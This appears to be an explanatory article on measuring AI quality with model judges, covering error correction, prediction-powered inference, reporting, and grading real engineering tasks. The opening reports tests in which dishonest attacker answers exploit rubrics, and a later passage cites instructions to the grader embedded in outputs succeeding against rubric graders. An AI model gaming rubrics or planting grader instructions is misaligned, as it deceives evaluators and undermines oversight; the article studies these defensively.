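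In the test, a rubric counts as exploited if an attacker's answer breaks a written standard of honesty for the question and still scores at least as well as the honest answer. Across 150 questions, 8% of the rubrics written by Claude Opus 5 and 26% of those written by GPT-5.4-mini were exploited, and the rates for nine other models fell in between. On 45 questions chosen for their difficulty, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate on these 45 questions from 36% to 22% for Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5.

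Rubrics based on the written standards were never exploited on the hard questions. This result is less impressive than it seems, because the same standards were used to judge which answers were dishonest. It still suggests that a rubric writer who knows the limits of the evidence can close these loopholes.

The rates depend heavily on which model checks for dishonesty. With the same 45 rubrics written by Claude Opus 5 and the same attacks and scores, the share of rubrics counted as exploited was 33% when Opus 5 did the checking, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other two models also flagged all 15 attacks that Opus flagged, but nobody has established which checker was right about the rest. Until someone does, the test is better for finding particular loopholes to repair than for certifying that a rubric is safe to train on.

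## Getting a trustworthy number from an imperfect judge

A developer who knows how often a judge errs can correct its scores. Measuring this error rate requires outputs that people have graded, so every correction method needs some human labels. The methods differ in how many labels they need and what they assume about the judge.

### From the true pass rate to the observed one

For whole outputs, a judge's sensitivity is the share of good outputs it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad outputs it fails. If a share *x* of a model's outputs is good, the formula from Collot and colleagues becomes

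observed rate = sensitivity × *x* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *x*)

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85, it passes 95% of good outputs and 15% of bad ones. When 60% of model A's outputs are good, its score is 0.57 + 0.06 = 0.63. When 70% of model B's outputs are good, its score is 0.665 + 0.045 = 0.71. The gap between the models shrinks from 10 points to 8. Both scores are also too high, because the judge wrongly passes more outputs than it wrongly fails. For models with more than 75% good outputs, the same judge's scores would be too low.

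The ranking is still correct. But suppose the judge's specificity is only 0.60 on A's outputs, perhaps because of self-preference. A's observed rate becomes 0.57 + 0.16 = 0.73, which puts it ahead of B.

### Correcting the score

Solving the formula for *x* gives the corrected rate:

*x* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For model B, this is (0.71 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.80 = 0.70. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and adds a margin of error. The denominator, *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. A small *J* magnifies every error in the other numbers.

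The margin has to include uncertainty about the judge's error rates as well as about the outputs. If *y* is the observed rate on *n* outputs, and people have labelled *m*₁ good and *m*₀ bad outputs to measure the sensitivity *s* and the specificity *c*, the variance of the corrected rate is roughly

[ *y*(1 − *y*)/*n* + *x*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *x*)² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ ] / *J*²

Suppose the judge grades 1,000 of model A's outputs and passes 63%, and people label another 200, of which 120 are good and 80 bad. Ignoring the judge's errors gives an estimate of 63% with a 95% margin of error of ±3.0 points, a range that excludes the true rate of 60%. Correcting for those errors gives 60% ± 6.2 points. The 200 human labels alone would have given a margin of ±6.8 points, so the judge's 1,000 verdicts added very little precision.

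Lee and colleagues work out when this correction is better than using human labels alone. For the correction to help, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both, even if it can grade unlimited outputs for free. None of the seven judges they tested on comparisons from Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval.

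Choosing which outputs to label can narrow the margin. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten good and ten bad outputs, then dividing the remaining labels according to the judge's pass rate and its two error rates. For the judge above, this means labeling equal numbers of good and bad outputs at a pass rate of 63%, and about five good outputs for every bad one at 90%.

### When the correction fails

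If the judge's specificity on A's outputs is 0.60 but the developer assumes 0.85, the corrected rate for A is (0.73 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.80 = 0.725. B's corrected rate is 0.70, so the correction increases A's false lead from 2 points to 2.5.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a much worse case in real data. Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma was ahead by 4.8 points according to the benchmark's answer key.

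| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The judge's *J* was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Using the same error rates for both models gave a less accurate result than the raw scores. Using separate error rates avoided false confidence but gave an interval too wide to be useful.

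Fiedler therefore recommends measuring *J* separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. A clear difference rules out shared error rates, but failing to find one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in *J* included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. This check also requires labels for each model, so sharing then saves much less labeling.

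A judge's error rates can also change over time. A company may update the judge model, or the graded model may improve until its remaining mistakes are harder to spot. Training against the judge can change the rates especially quickly. A developer should measure them again after any such change. A single overall rate may also mislead if the judge's errors vary between kinds of output. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the error rates into the estimate and allows them to differ between groups of outputs.

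### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* combines many judge scores with a few human labels and doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. People label a random sample of the outputs, the judge grades both the sample and the rest, and the estimate is

human pass rate on the sample + *w* × (judge's pass rate on the rest − judge's pass rate on the sample)

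The original method sets the weight *w* to 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses the weight from the data and gives a poor judge a weight near zero.

Suppose people label 100 of model A's outputs, and the judge has a specificity of 0.60 on them:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| People pass | 57 | 3 |
| People fail | 16 | 24 |

People pass 60% of the sample and the judge passes 73%. The judge also grades 2,000 other outputs and passes 72% of them. With a weight of 1, the estimate is 0.60 + (0.72 − 0.73) = 0.59. The judge's general leniency cancels out because it affects both of its pass rates. The remaining difference of 0.01 is weak evidence that the sample was slightly better than the other outputs.

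The best weight here is about 0.64, which gives an estimate of 59.4% with a margin of 7.7 points. The human labels alone give a margin of 9.6 points, and reducing that to 7.7 would take about 154 human labels in total.

Each model needs labels on its own outputs, so ranking ten models takes ten sets of labelled outputs. Even a good method can do little with a judge that barely beats guessing. In Fiedler's biology case, prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true figure, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points that excluded the true lead.

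The sample also has to be random. If people label whichever outputs look interesting, the judge's errors on those may differ from its errors on the rest. Lee and colleagues show that the method also becomes biased if the labelled outputs come from an older batch with a different share of good ones. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works then, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Standard versions of the method also assume that evaluators choose what to label without looking at earlier results, but a chatbot comparison site may use past votes to choose the next pair of models. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings that use such data.

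### How many labels a judge can save

The saving depends on the correlation *r* between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. With unlimited judge scores, each human label does the work of

1 / (1 − *r*²)

labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this factor can't exceed 2 if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, so a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed. Their proof makes four assumptions:

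- Every true verdict and every judge verdict is pass or fail.
- People label a random sample of the outputs.
- The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average.
- The judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's outputs are good.

The table shows how the saving falls as models improve, for a judge that keeps a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85.

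| Model's true pass rate | Judge's accuracy | Work done by each human label |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 91% | 2.9 labels |
| 80% | 93% | 2.6 labels |
| 90% | 94% | 2.0 labels |
| 95% | 94.5% | 1.6 labels |

In the last row, the judge correctly fails 4.25% of all outputs and wrongly fails 4.75%. More than half of the outputs it fails are good, so a "fail" verdict is not a reliable sign that an output is bad.

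In experiments on the question-answering benchmark MMLU, the factor usually stayed below 2, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model it graded. It exceeded 2 when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and was slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B when the judge gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. It was always below 2 on MT-Bench with GPT-4 as the judge. These are old models, but the proof applies to any judge that meets its conditions.

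The limit is higher if judging is easier than doing the task. Dorner and colleagues show that it rises to at most a factor of 4 when the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model. Clear rubric criteria may therefore allow larger savings, since strong judges often do well on them. General preferences are harder to judge. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of chatbot comparisons. If the judge and people each pick either side half the time, that is a correlation of 0.37, so 100 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts would give an estimate about as precise as 116 human labels alone. The paper trains a classifier to predict where GPT-5.2 will agree with people, so the estimate can leave out the less reliable verdicts.

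### Reporting the uncertainty

High agreement with people doesn't make raw judge scores safe to use in a statistical test. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated comparisons with no real difference and counted how often a biased judge produced a statistically significant one. For most measures of agreement on five-point ratings, false findings were most common when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". This is probably because systematic bias is easier to mistake for a real difference when a judge has little random error. For yes-or-no verdicts, a higher Cohen's kappa reduced false findings but didn't eliminate them.

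Arawjo's software, evalstats, applies prediction-powered inference to common statistical tests. It gives no result with fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo considers a judge worth using if its squared correlation with human verdicts is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. At 0.4, the judge makes a set of human labels about as informative as a set 1.5 times as large.

Fiedler recommends that a published score come with the following:

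- whether it is a raw or corrected score, and by which method
- how many human labels the correction used, and whether models shared them
- the judge's sensitivity, specificity and *J*, with intervals
- for comparisons, the difference in *J* between the models
- which sources of randomness the margin of error includes

If these figures look bad, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of picking the method with the most favourable result. Fiedler calculates intervals by *bootstrapping* (repeatedly resampling the data), but in Arawjo's simulations, such intervals were usually too narrow with fewer than 100 items.

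Official guidance is more general. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI, which is part of NIST, later used results from 22 language models to show that more detailed statistical models can often measure the uncertainty in benchmark scores more precisely. CAISI's three example benchmarks have answer keys, so its analysis doesn't address errors by a judge. For those errors, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, recommends validating automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, checking the grader for bias, and continuing with periodic human review.

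### Combining graders

A developer can reduce the judge's errors by giving it less to decide. Programs should check the outputs first and reject clear failures, such as code that doesn't run, a report without its required sections, or an answer that recommends more than the maximum dose. The judge then grades only the remaining outputs, on criteria that no program can check. This works only if the programs are sound, since an overly strict test will reject good work before a judge or a person sees it.

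A person should grade an output if its score is close to the pass mark, if repeated runs of the judge disagree, or if two judges from different companies disagree. A person should also grade any output that contains instructions to the grader. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, reports that attacks using such instructions succeeded 56.9% of the time on average against rubric-based graders. If the experts would accept either verdict, the developer should record that instead of forcing a choice.

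People also need to grade a random sample of the cases that look clear. A judge can make the same mistake in every run, and a system that forwards only marginal cases will never find those errors. Grading only the marginal cases would also make the judge look worse than it is, because they are harder than average.

### Putting comparisons on one scale

The judge can also combine two grading formats. Pairwise comparisons are good at ordering similar outputs, while rubrics show whether any of them is good enough. In one study that *SoK* describes, attorneys recovered the intended order of legal answers almost perfectly by comparing pairs, but barely at all with rubric scores. Rankings from different tasks can't be compared directly, however, because the best answer to a hard question may be worse than the worst answer to an easy one.

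Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, combine the two formats to evaluate search engines. Their method, from the AI company Cohere, has three stages:

1. A judge reads up to 150 documents for each search query in groups of ten and scores the documents in each group against one another. A statistical model turns the results into a tournament score for each document.
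2. The judge checks every document against the same five yes-or-no criteria, from "is its topic clearly related" to "does it treat the topic in depth".
3. A method from educational testing, *item response theory*, uses the answers to put the tournament scores for all queries on one scale.

In educational testing, questions that every student answers make it possible to compare students from different schools. Here the documents take the place of students and the criteria take the place of questions. The chance that a document passes a criterion is

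*σ*( *g* × (*a* × tournament score + *b* − *d*) )

where *σ* turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The difficulty *d* and the sharpness *g* belong to the criterion and are the same for every query. The numbers *a* and *b* stretch and shift the tournament scores of one query until they fit the judge's answers. Stretching and shifting can't change the order of documents within a query.

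On one set of queries, the criterion "directly answers the question" had a difficulty of 0.71, meaning that a document with a calibrated score of 0.71 has a 50% chance of passing it, regardless of the query. The same document has a 98% chance of being on topic and a 9% chance of covering the topic in depth.

The researchers compared the scores with grades from 46 people who hadn't seen the scores. Calibration raised the rank correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. The evidence has some weaknesses. The researchers designed the human graders' questions to resemble the rubric, and the grades measure how relevant a document seems, not whether it is true. Cohere also sells two of the 14 ranking systems in the study.

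Schmidt and colleagues suggest using the method for chatbot comparisons and for training, but have tested it only on search. The method would need criteria general enough to apply to every task, such as whether a change solves the stated problem. Most rubrics for fuzzy tasks are specific to one task, so they can't connect that task to the others.

### Collecting tasks from real work

All these methods need tasks and people who can grade them, and both are expensive for fuzzy work. The argument that benchmarks leave out fuzzy tasks came with a proposal for benchmarking real work, in which engineers produce tasks as a by-product of their jobs:

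1. Before starting a piece of work, the engineer saves a copy of the code and writes down the broad intention.
2. The engineer does the work as usual and saves the result.
3. An AI model turns the rough intention into a full specification that an agent can follow, and writes criteria for a model judge. The engineer checks both.
4. An agent attempts the task, starting from the saved copy.
5. The judge grades the attempt, or the engineer does.

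The engineer has just solved the problem, so they can grade an attempt quickly. One possible standard is whether the attempt could replace the engineer's own work. All the grading over a task's lifetime should take about as long as a person takes to do the task once. If each grading takes 5% of that time, or half an hour for a ten-hour task, this allows about 20 gradings. Clear failures take less time to grade than marginal attempts.

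Because the AI model writes the specification after seeing the engineer's solution, it may include so much detail that the task stops being fuzzy, or the criteria may demand choices that the specification never mentions, as many SWE-bench tests did. The proposal also acknowledges that some work, such as strategy documents and exploratory research, will remain hard to grade this way. Very long tasks could indirectly test some of the skills such work requires, because an agent with an ambitious goal has to set its own priorities.

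### One task from start to finish

Suppose an engineer writes this note: "Let customers download their invoices as a spreadsheet, without making the billing page more confusing." The work takes ten hours. Afterwards, a model writes a specification, three tests and a rubric, and the engineer corrects them. The tests check that the file opens, that its totals match the database and that customers can't download each other's invoices. The rubric's criteria include whether the change reuses the existing price-formatting code and whether the button's label describes what it will download.

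An agent attempts the task 100 times. Thirty attempts fail the tests, and the judge grades the other 70 against the rubric five times each. It clearly passes 45 and clearly fails 20. Its verdicts are split on the remaining five, and the majority verdict is a pass for three of them. The fully automatic score is therefore 48%.

The engineer grades the five marginal attempts and would accept two of them in place of the original work. The engineer then grades 15 of the other 95 attempts, chosen at random, without seeing the automatic verdicts:

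| | Automatic pass | Automatic fail |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer accepts | 5 | 1 |
| Engineer rejects | 2 | 7 |

Both wrongly passed attempts put the button where few customers would find it, and no criterion covered its placement. The wrongly failed attempt used a different file name from the one in the test, although the specification didn't require a particular name. The engineer can fix both faults before anyone uses the task again, but would then have to regrade these attempts to compare them with later ones.

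In this sample, the engineer accepted 40% and the automatic graders passed 46.7%. The graders passed 47.5% of the other 80 attempts. With a weight of about 0.5, prediction-powered inference gives 40% + 0.5 × (47.5% − 46.7%) = 40.4%. The engineer also accepted 40% of the marginal attempts, so the overall estimate is about 40%, 8 points below the automatic score. The margin of error is roughly 20 points either way, so the automatic score could still be right.

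The 20 gradings took ten hours and used up the task's grading budget on one agent. A developer with 40 such tasks would do better to have the engineers grade two random attempts per task for each agent. That would give 80 labels per agent, with a margin of about 9 points if the judge were equally accurate on the other tasks. Each task's budget would then last for ten agents.
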